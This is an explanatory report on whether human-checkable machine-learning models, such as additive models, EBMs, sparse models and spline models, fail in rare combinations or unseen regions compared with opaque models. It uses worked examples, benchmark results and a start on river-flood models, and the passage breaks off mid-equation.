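# Whether human-checkable models fail in rare and extreme conditions

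## What checkable models are, and why rare combinations could defeat them

A checkable model is a predictive model whose form lets a person or an algorithm inspect how its inputs produce its output. An opaque model has no such restriction on its form. Opaque models include large neural networks and boosted tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Both kinds of model learn from past records and can predict well, but an inspector can find out more about a checkable model before anyone relies on it.

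Much of the interest in checkable models comes from fields where a wrong prediction does harm. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, mention healthcare, criminal justice and finance, where the law may require people to understand how a model arrives at its predictions. To make a model checkable, designers restrict it, usually by not letting its inputs act together in arbitrary ways. Some researchers hold that this restriction does not reduce accuracy on tables of records. But accuracy is normally averaged over all test cases, and cases in which several unusual things happen at once are too rare to affect the average much. Errors in these cases are often the most harmful, as when a patient has two uncommon conditions or heavy rain coincides with a high sea.

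Some models are easier to check than others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) sorts models by three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation, as with a short linear formula. It is decomposable if each part makes sense separately, even if there are too many parts to hold in mind at once. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can inspect its procedure from input to output, as when it predicts by looking up the most similar stored cases. Additive models, the most studied checkable design, are decomposable.

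### Four kinds of checkable model

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a constant and x₁ to x_d are the inputs. Each curve f_j can take any shape that fits the data, but it depends only on x_j. For example, a car insurance quote is an additive model if it adds separate amounts for the driver's age, yearly mileage and postcode. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, call a model "glass-box" if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. An additive model meets that test with one plot per input.

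The plots still need to be read with care, because when two inputs carry nearly the same information, the fitting procedure can move an effect from one curve to the other with almost no change in the predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue for restraint in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical work.

A pairwise additive model has extra terms for chosen pairs of inputs:

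f(x) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

An additive model that also includes terms for pairs of inputs is called a GA2M in papers, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one kind. For example, an insurance quote becomes pairwise additive when the insurer adds a table for age and engine power together, so that a powerful car raises the price more for a 20-year-old driver than for a 50-year-old. An inspector can still plot every term. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs (30 inputs give 435 pairs), so modellers usually keep only some.

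A sparse model uses few inputs, few terms or few connections. For example, a used-car valuation might use only age, mileage and make, and ignore the other forty entries on the form. Neural networks can also be sparse. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists networks with few non-zero weights in the same table as additive models and EBMs. A sparse model may let its few inputs interact freely.

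A modular model consists of parts with stated jobs. A forecast of a heating bill might have one part for the heat a house loses, another for the gas the boiler burns to replace it, and a third for the tariff. This design is checkable because the householder can compare the second part's output with the gas meter. But the parts must actually do their stated jobs. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, point to several studies in which networks built as modules and trained as a whole did not divide the work as intended.

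### Interactions and the second difference

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects of the inputs do not add up to. For two inputs, one with values a and a′ and the other with values b and b′, the second difference measures it:

f(a,b) − f(a,b′) − f(a′,b) + f(a′,b′)

The expression compares the effect of changing a′ to a when the other input is b with the effect of the same change when the other input is b′. If the two effects are equal, the result is zero.

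Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, proves that this property defines additive models, provided that every combination of input values is allowed. A function is a sum of single-input curves exactly when, for every input, the difference for that input against all the others together is zero everywhere. If the function is such a sum, the differences are zero because each curve value is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if all the differences are zero, changing one input to a reference value shifts the output by an amount that depends only on that input. Repeating this for each input in turn shows that the function is a constant plus a sum of separate shifts, which is an additive model.

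Large interactions do occur. *Quantifying and estimating additive measures of interaction from case-control data* (2017) reports on smokers in Nordic data who also carried two genetic risk factors for a disease. Their added risk, relative to people with none of the three factors, was 2.38 times what the separate effects predicted.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a risk is 1% with no warning sign, 2% with either of two signs and 4% with both. The second difference is one percentage point, but it is zero on a logarithmic scale because each sign doubles the risk. Many additive models for yes-or-no outcomes add effects on the log-odds scale, which is close to a logarithmic scale when risks are small. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that such a model can produce an interaction in the probabilities without an interaction term.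 Additive models can therefore reproduce some joint effects, specifically those that become sums on the model's scale.

### Two warning signs, worked in full

Suppose two independent warning signs each occur in 5% of cases. Harm is 10 for each sign present, plus 10 more if both are. Let I₁ and I₂ equal 1 when the corresponding sign is present and 0 otherwise, and let p = 0.05. Then

harm = 10·I₁ + 10·I₂ + 10·I₁·I₂

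and the second difference is 30 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 10.

An additive model has no product term, so the best it can do is to absorb part of the product into the separate effects. The identity

I₁·I₂ = (I₁ − p)(I₂ − p) + p·I₁ + p·I₂ − p²

shows how much it can absorb. The last three terms are additive. The remaining product averages to zero over I₂ whatever the value of I₁, and the same holds the other way round, so no single-input curve can reduce it further. The best additive fit is therefore

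10.5·I₁ + 10.5·I₂ − 0.025

and the residual, the harm that the fit misses, is 10(I₁ − p)(I₂ − p). This is what Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, call a pure interaction effect: variation that no smaller set of inputs can account for.

| Signs present | Share of cases | True harm | Additive prediction | Residual | Share of squared error |
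|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.25% |
| Exactly one | 9.5% | 10 | 10.475 | −0.475 | 9.5% |
| Both | 0.25% | 30 | 20.975 | 9.025 | 90.25% |

The additive model's fit looks excellent on the average score. Each sign has variance p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so the additive part has variance 2 × 10.5² × 0.0475 = 10.474. The residual has variance 100 × 0.0475² = 0.226, so the model explains 10.474 of the total variance of 10.699, or 97.9%. But in the one case in 400 where both signs occur, it predicts 20.975 instead of 30.

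By the same algebra, the joint case has frequency p² and squared residual 100(1 − p)⁴, so it contributes 100p²(1 − p)⁴ to the total squared error of 100p²(1 − p)². Its share of the error is therefore (1 − p)², or 90.25% when p = 0.05, and approaches 100% as the signs become rarer. If each sign occurred in half of all cases, the additive model would explain slightly less of the variance, 94.7%, but the joint case would make up a quarter of the cases and account for only a quarter of the error.

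The fit also depends on how common the signs were in the training data. If each sign becomes twice as frequent after training, the joint case becomes four times as frequent, and the average squared error of the old fit rises from 0.226 to 0.856. (Independence keeps the sums short. Signs that tend to occur together make the joint case less rare and give it more weight in the fit.)

Geneticists have dealt with the same arithmetic for decades, because genes interacted in the laboratory while most of the genetic variation in populations looked additive. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) attributes this partly to the rarity of gene variants. In one of its models, two genes affect a trait only through their interaction, and the trait is high when their variants match and low when they do not. When the rarer variant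 of each gene has a frequency of 0.4, only 14% of the genetic variance is additive, but at a frequency of 0.1 the additive share is 88%. In a simulation in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, interactions between genes generated almost half of the variation in genetic value but appeared as only 5% of the genetic variance. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* describes as a persistent misconception the belief that a large interaction must explain much of the variation in a population. A high score for an additive model is therefore weak evidence that the underlying effects are additive.

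A machine-learning experiment by Di Cecco is consistent with this. He trained a neural network on California house prices with a mild penalty on second differences. The penalty removed 91% of the network's measured interaction, while the average squared error rose by only about 2%, from 0.370 to 0.378. The experiment does not show where the added error occurred, so it cannot confirm that the error came from rare combinations.

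Even a model that allows pairs can miss a rare interaction, because someone has to choose which pairs to include. One common method, which Zhang and colleagues describe, adds pairs one at a time according to how much each reduces the remaining error. In the worked example, adding the right pair reduces the average squared error by 0.226. An interaction of 1.9 between two signs that each occur half the time would reduce it by the same amount, so a procedure that ranks pairs by average error would rank a rare interaction of 10 and a common one of 1.9 equally. The same problem arises in sparse models when designers drop terms that contribute little to the average. And if harm jumps only when three signs coincide, a pairwise additive model will miss part of the jump even if it includes every pair.

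Modular models are harder to judge in advance. A part that describes how two causes work together can get a rare combination right without having seen many examples of it, but a missing link between two parts can make the model get the combination wrong.

### Why the opaque model may do no better

The example so far assumes that the additive model has the exact averages, so its errors come only from its additive form. A model without that restriction can represent the extra 10, but it has to estimate it from records, few of which contain both signs.

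Suppose actual harm varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 10, or a variance of 100. An unrestricted model that treats the joint case separately must estimate the harm in that case from about n/400 of the n training records, so its squared error there is about 100 ÷ (n/400) = 40,000/n. The additive model's squared error in the joint case is about 81, the square of 9.025, however many records there are. The two errors are equal at n = 491, so with fewer records the additive model is more accurate even in the case that its form gets wrong. Including the additive model's own sampling error, about 3,900/n, lowers this threshold to about 440 records.

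With 10,000 records, the unrestricted model is instead the more accurate one in the joint case, with a squared error of about 4, compared with 81 for the restricted model. This difference would hardly change the average score. With this much noise, even a perfect model has an average squared error of 100, and leaving out the interaction raises it to 100.23.

Statisticians call the two sources of error bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains with unlimited data because the model's form is wrong, and variance is the error from having a limited sample. Real opaque models use information from similar cases instead of estimating every combination separately. This lowers their variance but adds some bias, so the figure of 500 applies only to this example.

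Small datasets tend to favour additive models. Di Cecco compared several kinds of additive model with an ordinary neural network on three clinical datasets of 303 to 768 patients. The additive models had lower average error in every comparison except one, where additive boosted trees did slightly worse than the network at predicting the progression of diabetes. He calls the usual trade-off between additivity and accuracy "a large-n statement", where n is the number of records. The results show that variance matters in datasets of this size, but because they are averages, they don't show how accurate the models are for patients with rare combinations of conditions.

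### Rare combinations and unseen regions

A rare combination is a set of conditions that occur together in the training data, but not often. An unseen region is outside the conditions that the training data cover. The same event can be either, depending on the sample. In samples of 500 records, the two warning signs occur together 1.25 times on average, but about 29% of samples contain no such case.

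The distinction matters because more data can correct an error in a rare combination, at least for a model whose form permits the interaction. In an unseen region the records do not show whether there is an interaction, and every prediction rests on an assumption. The additive assumption is that the second difference is zero, which gives a prediction for the missing corner:

f(a,b) = f(a,b′) + f(a′,b) − f(a′,b′)

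If the true relationship is additive, this formula is exactly right. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) works out which unseen combinations such sums can predict from a given set of observed ones. In the warning-signs example, the formula gives 10 + 10 − 0 = 20, but the true harm is 30.

Opaque models may make the same assumption without anyone having chosen it. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied kernel models, which predict a new case from its similarity to the training cases and which approximate some neural networks. They assumed that similarity depends only on how many components two cases share. With two components, such a model can fit any pair that occurs in training, because it has a separate value for that pair. It has no such value for a pair that never occurred, so it predicts the sum of a value for each component. Their theory also described how several kinds of deep network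 behaved when trained on similar tasks. Under these conditions, an opaque model can predict rare combinations better than an additive model can, but it has no advantage on unseen ones.

Results on real data are more mixed. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, trained models only on the effects of single cancer drugs on cells, then tested them on drug combinations. On one collection of drug screens, an additive neural network had a mean squared error of 1.675, against 2.519 for a plain network. On a larger collection, the figures were 0.731 and 0.807. They then took six other datasets and trained only on records in which at most one input was far from its usual value. With the smallest training sets, about a tenth of the gas-turbine and wing-noise records, the additive network's error was much higher than the plain network's, at 47.0 against 7.48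 for the turbines and 15.0 against 4.54 for the wings. A third model, which combined an additive part with a restricted form of interaction, beat both networks on the turbines, the wings and the smaller drug collection, but did worse than both on the larger one. No design was best on every kind of unseen combination, as one would expect if each relies on an assumption that suits only some data.

### Three questions for every case

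Theory thus leaves room for opposite outcomes, and the evidence has to come from particular models in particular conditions. Three questions apply to each case:

- Does the checkable model get worse in rare conditions?
- Does the opaque model get less bad there?
- Can anyone tell beforehand?

Rare conditions are hard for every model, so evidence that checkable models fail in them means little without a comparison to opaque models. The comparison also needs details that an average score leaves out: which restriction the checkable model had, what the opaque model was, how rare the conditions were, and whether the training data contained any of them.

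Checkability is supposed to help with the third question. In the warning-signs example, plots of the additive model show two effects of 10.5 but don't reveal that an interaction is missing. An analyst can look for it in the records by taking the average harm in each of the four groups and computing the second difference. With 10,000 records the result has a standard error of about 2.1, so an interaction of 10 is easy to detect. With 500 records the standard error is about 10 if the sample contains one joint case and about 8 if it contains two, so the analyst cannot reliably tell the same interaction from noise. The analyst can still use the form of the model to calculate its highest and lowest possible outputs, and an expert may recognise one of those as wrong for reasons that are not in the data.

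## Additive models on tables of records

### The dispute over average scores

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for checkable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Many organisations kept an opaque model and added a simpler one to explain its predictions. Rudin objected that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the opaque model could replace it. Rudin also disputed the belief that checkable models are usually less accurate. On properly prepared tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past arrests, Rudin argued that simple models often do about as well as opaque ones. Part of the reasoning is that a dataset often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large collection of such models probably includes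 one that people can read.

Equal accuracy here means an equal average score. Rudin could be right about averages, but that would not show how the models perform in rare conditions, where the additive fit to the two warning signs went wrong.

The benchmark by Billa et al. compares readable methods with each other. It tests nine methods for predicting a number on 137 datasets, and seven for answering a yes-or-no question on 79. EBMs did best at predicting numbers, but their scores were not significantly different from those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. On yes-or-no questions, EBMs had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were too close to rank. The benchmark included no opaque model, so it cannot test Rudin's claim directly.

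Billa's team also tested the regression methods on outcomes missing from the training data. They divided each dataset into quarters by outcome, trained on three and tested on the fourth. EBMs, symbolic regression and a neural additive model still ranked highest, while decision trees and polynomial formulas fell in rank. Trees and polynomials can represent interactions freely, so this is mild evidence that additive structure helps in unfamiliar conditions. But a very high house price may come from one extreme feature or several moderate ones, and splitting the data by outcome does not distinguish these cases.

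Other studies do include opaque models. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared models on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, scoring each model by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A purely additive EBM averaged 86.6%, the same as an opaque ensemble of boosted trees that could represent interactions. A random forest, also an opaque ensemble of trees, averaged 85.5%. On one dataset, which records deaths in intensive care, the random forest scored 86.0% and the EBM 83.4%.

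*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models by squared error when predicting numbers on small tables. An EBM with four chosen interactions had an average rank of 2.37, better than XGBoost (a library for boosted trees) at 3.30 but worse than TabPFN (a large neural network trained on artificial tables) at 1.63. Models without interaction terms do less well on this kind of task. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost beat a purely additive model on 12 of 14 regression datasets and 5 of 10 yes-or-no datasets.

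Rudin's claim thus fits yes-or-no questions fairly well, but a readable model that predicts numbers often needs interaction terms to match the accuracy of a black box. Those terms are difficult to choose. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, argues that ranking pairs of inputs by the remaining error, as EBMs do, can give low priority to two inputs that predict little separately but a lot together. The paper's alternative method scores a pair by how much more the inputs reveal about the outcome together than separately. This method beat EBMs on the datasets where such pairs mattered most, although EBMs were slightly more accurate over the full set of 40 datasets.

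### Hard regions cut out of the data

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing which pairs of inputs to include by including every pair. The curves in their pairwise additive model are splines, which consist of short pieces joined at adjustable points called knots. Each input gets seven terms: the input itself, three curves made of straight segments and three smooth curves. The three curves of each kind have 4, 16 and 64 knots. Each pair of inputs also gets seven terms, each the product of the two inputs' matching terms. Training sets the shapes of the curves and the weight of every term.

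On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets of tabular records, this spline model ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at both two-class and multi-class classification, without being tuned for each dataset. Its average scores were therefore competitive with those of the leading opaque models, though not the best.

Their main experiment tested unseen regions. They took regression datasets that had only numerical inputs and used an evolutionary search to find a region inside each dataset that was hard to predict from the rest. The search worked as follows:

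1. It proposed a set of candidate regions, each a single connected piece.
2. For each candidate, a simple learner trained on the records outside the region and predicted those inside it.
3. The search moved towards regions where the learner did worst, and saved each new region that lowered its score.

For 28 datasets the learner was nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training records. For 12 it was a support vector machine, which fits a smooth function. Dimitriadis and his co-authors did up to five runs per dataset and kept the regions whose scores fell in the lowest third of the range. They then trained the spline model and LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, on the records outside each region and tested both on the records inside it.

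They scored each model by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average of the test outcomes, and negative, with no lower limit, for worse ones. For each dataset, they calculated how far each model's score dropped between an ordinary random test and a test on the cut regions. The spline model's advantage is LightGBM's drop minus the spline model's drop.

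The mean advantage across the 22 datasets in the final comparison was 0.247 (95% interval 0.048 to 0.488), and the median was about 0.12. The spline model had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22, and on 16 of them it was also more accurate inside the cut regions. The table gives examples, including one dataset outside the 22.

| Dataset | Spline model, ordinary test | LightGBM, ordinary test | Spline model, cut regions | LightGBM, cut regions |
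|---|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.904 | −0.275 |
| stock | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.802 | 0.450 |
| pole | 0.958 | 0.989 | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| kin8nm | 0.611 | 0.824 | 0.119 | 0.474 |
| Bias-correction-r | 0.924 | 0.933 | 0.111 | 0.748 |
| cpu-small (excluded) | 0.977 | 0.979 | −231.819 | −5.470 |

On the stock and treasury data, both models were almost perfect on the ordinary test, but the opaque model lost far more accuracy in the gap than the checkable one. These results count against the view that checkable models always fail first.

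### How far the result holds

Two datasets pull up the mean, laptop prices with an advantage of 2.117 and treasury with 1.249. The mean over the other 20 is 0.103. The laptop data should have been excluded under Dimitriadis and colleagues' rule, which drops any dataset on which neither model scored above zero in the cut regions. On the laptop data, the spline model scored −0.012 and LightGBM −2.356. Removing only that dataset lowers the mean to 0.158 but barely changes the median, so the median is the better summary.

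The exclusion rules matter more. The search produced usable regions for 40 datasets, and the researchers dropped 18 of those datasets after seeing the results. They excluded datasets where both models failed in the cut regions, where both scored above 0.9 there, or where neither predicted well even on the ordinary test. These exclusions make sense for comparing two working models, but a user does not know in advance where both will fail.

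Over all 40 datasets, the spline model had the smaller drop on 24, with a median advantage of about 0.05. This count is weak evidence of any advantage, because if each model were equally likely to have the smaller drop on any dataset, the spline model would do so on at least 24 of 40 about 13% of the time. The corresponding chance for at least 18 of 22 is only about 0.2%. The mean over all 40 is a disadvantage of about 8 because of two excluded datasets, cpu-act and cpu-small. On both, the spline model's R-squared was above 0.97 in the ordinary test but fell to −111 and −232 in the cut regions, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM.

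Neither model was usable in those regions, but the spline model was much further off. Its squared error, relative to the spread of the outcomes, was about 17 times LightGBM's on cpu-act and 36 times on cpu-small. This is probably because boosted trees build their predictions from averages of training outcomes, which usually keeps them near values seen in training. A product of two curves has no such limit, so if each curve is somewhat wrong in a gap, the product can be very wrong. These two datasets may matter more than the 18 favourable ones to a user who cares most about the largest possible error.

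The learner that guided the search may also have influenced the result. Boosted trees predict a new case from training records that fall on the same side of many thresholds, somewhat like nearest neighbours. A region where nearest neighbours predicts poorly could therefore be harder for LightGBM than for a spline model. The data fit this explanation only loosely. The mean advantage was 0.31 on the 16 datasets where nearest neighbours guided the search and 0.07 on the six where the support vector machine did, but the medians were closer, at 0.12 and 0.08.

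All of the regions lie inside the range of the data, which helps a pairwise additive model. Suppose a table has three inputs and the search removes every record in which all three are near the middle of their ranges. Records with a middling first and second input remain, as long as the third is high or low. The same is true of every other pair, so the model can still learn all of its curves and pair terms. Its predictions in the gap rely only on the assumption that there is no interaction among all three inputs. Dimitriadis and his co-authors argue more generally that a gap in many dimensions is often much smaller, or absent, when only one or two inputs are considered at a time.

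The experiment is therefore good evidence about new combinations of familiar values. It does not cover a record flood or a record temperature, where at least one input is outside its previous range and there is no data for fitting its curve there.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from additivity. The spline model differs from LightGBM both in its restriction to pairs of inputs and in its smooth curves. The experiment did not include a smooth opaque model, such as a neural network, or a purely additive version of the spline model. The researchers note only that single-input curves alone did worse on the datasets they tried. Šola and colleagues did compare an additive network with a plain one in their drug-combination experiments, and the additive network had the lower error.

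Including every pair also makes the model harder to read, since 20 inputs already give 190 pair plots. But the published plots mark where the training records lie, so a reader can see where a surface has no data behind it. In several plots, the surface slopes steeply in such places. A reader can notice this before relying on a prediction, whereas LightGBM provides no comparable picture.

### The robot arm

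The spline model's loss on kin8nm shows where restricting a model to interactions between pairs of inputs can fail. The data come from a simulated robot arm with eight joints. The inputs are the joint angles, and the outcome is the distance from the end of the arm to a target point.

The geometry of an arm produces interactions among many inputs. In a simplified flat arm with links of length 1, the horizontal position of the end is

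cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂) + cos(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) + …

because turning one joint swings every link beyond it. The third term depends on three angles at once. If each angle varies independently and evenly between −90° and 90°, the best additive model explains 11% of the variance of that term, and the best pairwise additive model explains 83%. The eighth term depends on all eight angles, and there even the best pairwise model explains only about 7%.

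The real dataset is three-dimensional and its outcome is a distance, so these percentages do not carry over directly, but the test scores are consistent with the same pattern. With no region removed, the spline model scored 0.611 on kin8nm and LightGBM scored 0.824, by far the largest gap in LightGBM's favour on any ordinary test among the 22 datasets. The spline model already included a term for every pair of inputs, so missing pairs cannot explain the gap. Interactions among three or more joints probably explain much of it. The spline model may also lose accuracy because it builds each pair term from a few products of single-input curves, which cannot represent every two-input surface.

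In the cut regions the checkable spline model fell to 0.119 and LightGBM to 0.474. The spline model was already well behind on the ordinary test, so there was some warning of this result. There was no such warning of the largest loss among the 22 datasets, which was on Bias-correction-r. The two models were within 0.01 of each other on the ordinary test, but in the cut regions the spline model scored 0.111 and LightGBM 0.748.

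### Removing interactions from an ordinary network

The quadrilateral loss, which Di Cecco introduced in July 2026, allows a more controlled comparison. It penalises interactions during a neural network's training without changing the network's form, so the same kind of network can be made more or less additive.

The penalty works by swapping values between records. Take two training records, x and x̃, and one input i. Let x′ be the first record with the second record's value of i, and let x̃′ be the second record with the first record's value. The network predicts all four, and the interaction is

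Q = f(x) − f(x′) − f(x̃′) + f(x̃)

This is the second difference of input i against all the other inputs together. Training minimises the usual squared error plus λ times the average of Q². With λ = 0 the network is unrestricted, and as λ grows it becomes nearly additive. Di Cecco used differences between whole records because the more obvious measure, a mixed derivative, fails for many networks whose output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The mixed derivative is zero on every piece even when the creases produce a large interaction.

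On the California house prices, the mild penalty that removed 91% of the interaction reduced accuracy very little. Removing almost all of the remaining 9% raised the squared error from 0.378 to 0.470. Di Cecco concludes that the network had learned many unnecessary interactions, along with a few necessary ones.

Removing interactions sometimes improved the predictions. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, a moderate penalty on interactions reduced the squared error from 0.480 to 0.454, and the error fell in all ten repetitions. On 1,030 samples of concrete, only the smallest penalty helped, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. When records are few, an unrestricted network can fit noise as if it were an interaction, and the penalty prevents some of this overfitting.

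The measure of interaction is an average, so this result is weak evidence that rare interactions are unimportant. In the example of the two warning signs, the average of Q² would be 25 if each sign occurred in half of all cases, but 0.9 if each occurred in 5%, although the interaction is 10 in both. The penalty would therefore do little to remove the rare interaction, and a low average would be weak evidence that there is none. Di Cecco makes no claim about interactions outside the training data, where a network that looks additive on average may not be additive.

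Di Cecco also tracked which inputs kept their interactions during training. Latitude and longitude started with the largest interactions, but the penalty reduced them more than a thousandfold. It reduced the smallest, those of average household occupancy, only sixfold. Over 20 training runs on four datasets, the initial size of an interaction only weakly predicted how much of it survived, with an average rank correlation of 0.25. A designer who measures interactions in an opaque model and keeps the largest for a pairwise additive model may therefore keep the wrong ones.

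### Sparse models and small groups

A rare condition can involve a single input, rather than a combination, that matters only for a small group of people. A sparse model can drop that input or give it little weight with almost no effect on its average score. Chang and colleagues examined this with two versions of a purely additive EBM. The standard version improves the curve of each input in turn, so it uses every input to some extent. The sparser version always improves whichever curve reduces the error most, so it relies on a few strong inputs.

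They compared the two versions by racial group on two well-known datasets. COMPAS records whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended, and Adult records whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured cross-entropy loss, which rises when a model gives the true outcome a low probability.

| Dataset and group | People | Loss, standard EBM | Loss, sparser EBM | Change |
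|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.27% |
| Adult, Indian/Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.13% |
| Adult, Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.05% |

The COMPAS figures for the small groups are too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the group of 31 people, the average loss rose by 0.03, so the total loss rose by about 0.93. A model can add 0.92 to the total by lowering the probability of what one person actually did from 50% to 20%. In the group of 11, the loss went down. Each training run set aside 15% of the records for testing, which would leave about five people from the group of 31 and two from the group of 11. Chang's team gave no margin of error for the groups.

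When the researchers removed race from the standard EBM, the loss rose by 0.10% overall and by 6.08% for the group of 31, close to the increase from the sparser model. This suggests that the sparser model did worse on this group because it made little use of race, although the sample is still small.

The Adult data are more informative because the small groups have about 300 people each. The sparser model did worse for everyone, and its loss rose almost four times as much for the 271 people in the group labelled Other as for the whole population. For the group of 311, the increase was close to the overall one. These results are consistent with sparsity harming small groups more, but the evidence comes mainly from the group labelled Other.

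Both models in this comparison are checkable, so the comparison shows a drawback of sparsity, not an advantage of opaque models. Readers also could not see the problem in the sparser model's plots. For COMPAS, those plots showed almost no effect of race, while the standard EBM's plots showed a clear one, although the two models had nearly the same overall accuracy.

Comparing several additive models can reveal where their curves are unreliable. In Di Cecco's experiments, four methods of fitting an additive model to the California data produced similar curves where records were plentiful and different ones where they were sparse. Chang's team likewise found that spline models produced overconfident curves in regions with few records. If two kinds of additive model produce different curves in some region, an analyst has a reason to distrust both there. Agreement is weaker evidence that the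 curves are right, because all additive models leave out the same interactions.

### Separate curves for separate regions

A conditionally additive local model, or CALM, tries to restore some of the missing interactions without using pair plots. It gives an input several curves and uses simple conditions on the other inputs to choose among them. Its formula is

f(x) = β₀ + Σ f_i^(r)(x_i)

where r is the region that the other inputs select for input i. For yes-or-no questions the sum is on the log-odds scale. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m. the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A purely additive model has to average these two patterns into one curve.

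Training a CALM begins with an opaque model, usually XGBoost. For each input, the procedure searches for conditions that divide the data into regions where the input's effect in the opaque model is more uniform. It keeps the divisions that most help reproduce the opaque model's predictions, then fits the curves to the original data. By default a curve can depend on up to two conditions, which allows interactions among three inputs. In one artificial example with a three-way interaction, R-squared was 0.476 for a purely additive model, 0.711 for a pairwise model and 0.990 for a CALM.

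*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports more modest gains on real data. CALMs beat a purely additive EBM on 11 of 24 datasets and tied with it on the other 13. They beat an EBM with pairwise interactions on one dataset, tied with it on 12 and lost to it on 11. Where XGBoost outperformed the additive model, CALMs typically closed about a third of the gap.

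These are again average scores, and the training procedure can easily miss rare interactions. It keeps a division only if the division improves the match with the opaque model by at least 0.01 in R-squared. If the two warning signs each occurred in 2% of cases, their interaction would account for only 0.9% of the variance, so the procedure would reject it even if the opaque model had learned it perfectly. A CALM also cannot recover an interaction that the opaque model failed to learn. It therefore helps with interactions that affect many cases, but a designer worried about a particular rare combination would need to add that division by hand.

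On average, a CALM has about eight more curves for the reader to keep track of than an additive model, while an EBM with pairs has about 15 extra surfaces. Refitting can also change a CALM's conditions. When the developers trained each model on five overlapping parts of its data, the complete set of conditions stayed the same for 71% of inputs.

The curves can also mislead a reader when an input has its own curve and also determines which curve applies to another input. In the rentals model, the effect of temperature depends on whether the hour is before or after 6:30 a.m. Moving the hour past that point therefore changes the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows, depending on the other inputs. The plots mark these jumps with a dotted line and an arrow, but the reader has to remember to add them to what the curve shows.

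In a test with 25 people, participants correctly answered only 54% of questions about the effect of the hour when using a CALM's curves, and 34% when using a pairwise model's plots. More than half of the participants described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning. The developers showed everyone the two kinds of plot in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference.

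## River floods: models built on water balance

The models in the last section predict each record separately. River flow also depends on earlier weather, because a storm that dry ground would absorb can cause a flood when the ground is already wet. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks*, cite a finding that only 18% to 44% of extreme annual floods coincided with the heaviest rainfall. Rain and stored water therefore interact, and a model has to get their joint effect right. (Near the coast, a high sea can add to the flood, which is a separate problem.)

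A catchment is the land that drains to a given point on a river. Hydrologists often give the flow at that point in millimetres per day, meaning the day's flow spread evenly over the catchment, so that they can compare it with rainfall. Many flood models keep a water balance:

water stored now = water stored before + rain − river flow − other losses

Unlike an additive model, a model that follows this rule can let inputs interact. It is restricted instead by having to account for every millimetre of rain.

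The usual average score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which is R-squared applied to river flow, so 1 is again perfect.

### Three kinds of flood model

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an opaque model that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The memory is a set of numbers called cell states, often 64 or 128 of them. At each step the network computes three gates for every cell, each between 0 and 1, from the current weather and its own previous output. It then updates each cell state c and produces an output h:

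cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ

hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old state remains. The input gate i sets how much of the new information g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the state affects the prediction. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A final layer multiplies each h by a weight and adds the results to predict the river flow. The cell states have no units, and no constraint makes the water leaving the model match the water entering it.

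Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, redesigned the network so that it conserves water. In a mass-conserving LSTM, the cells hold millimetres of water:

mₜ = Rₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·xₜ

cₜ = (1 − oₜ)·mₜ

hₜ = oₜ·mₜ

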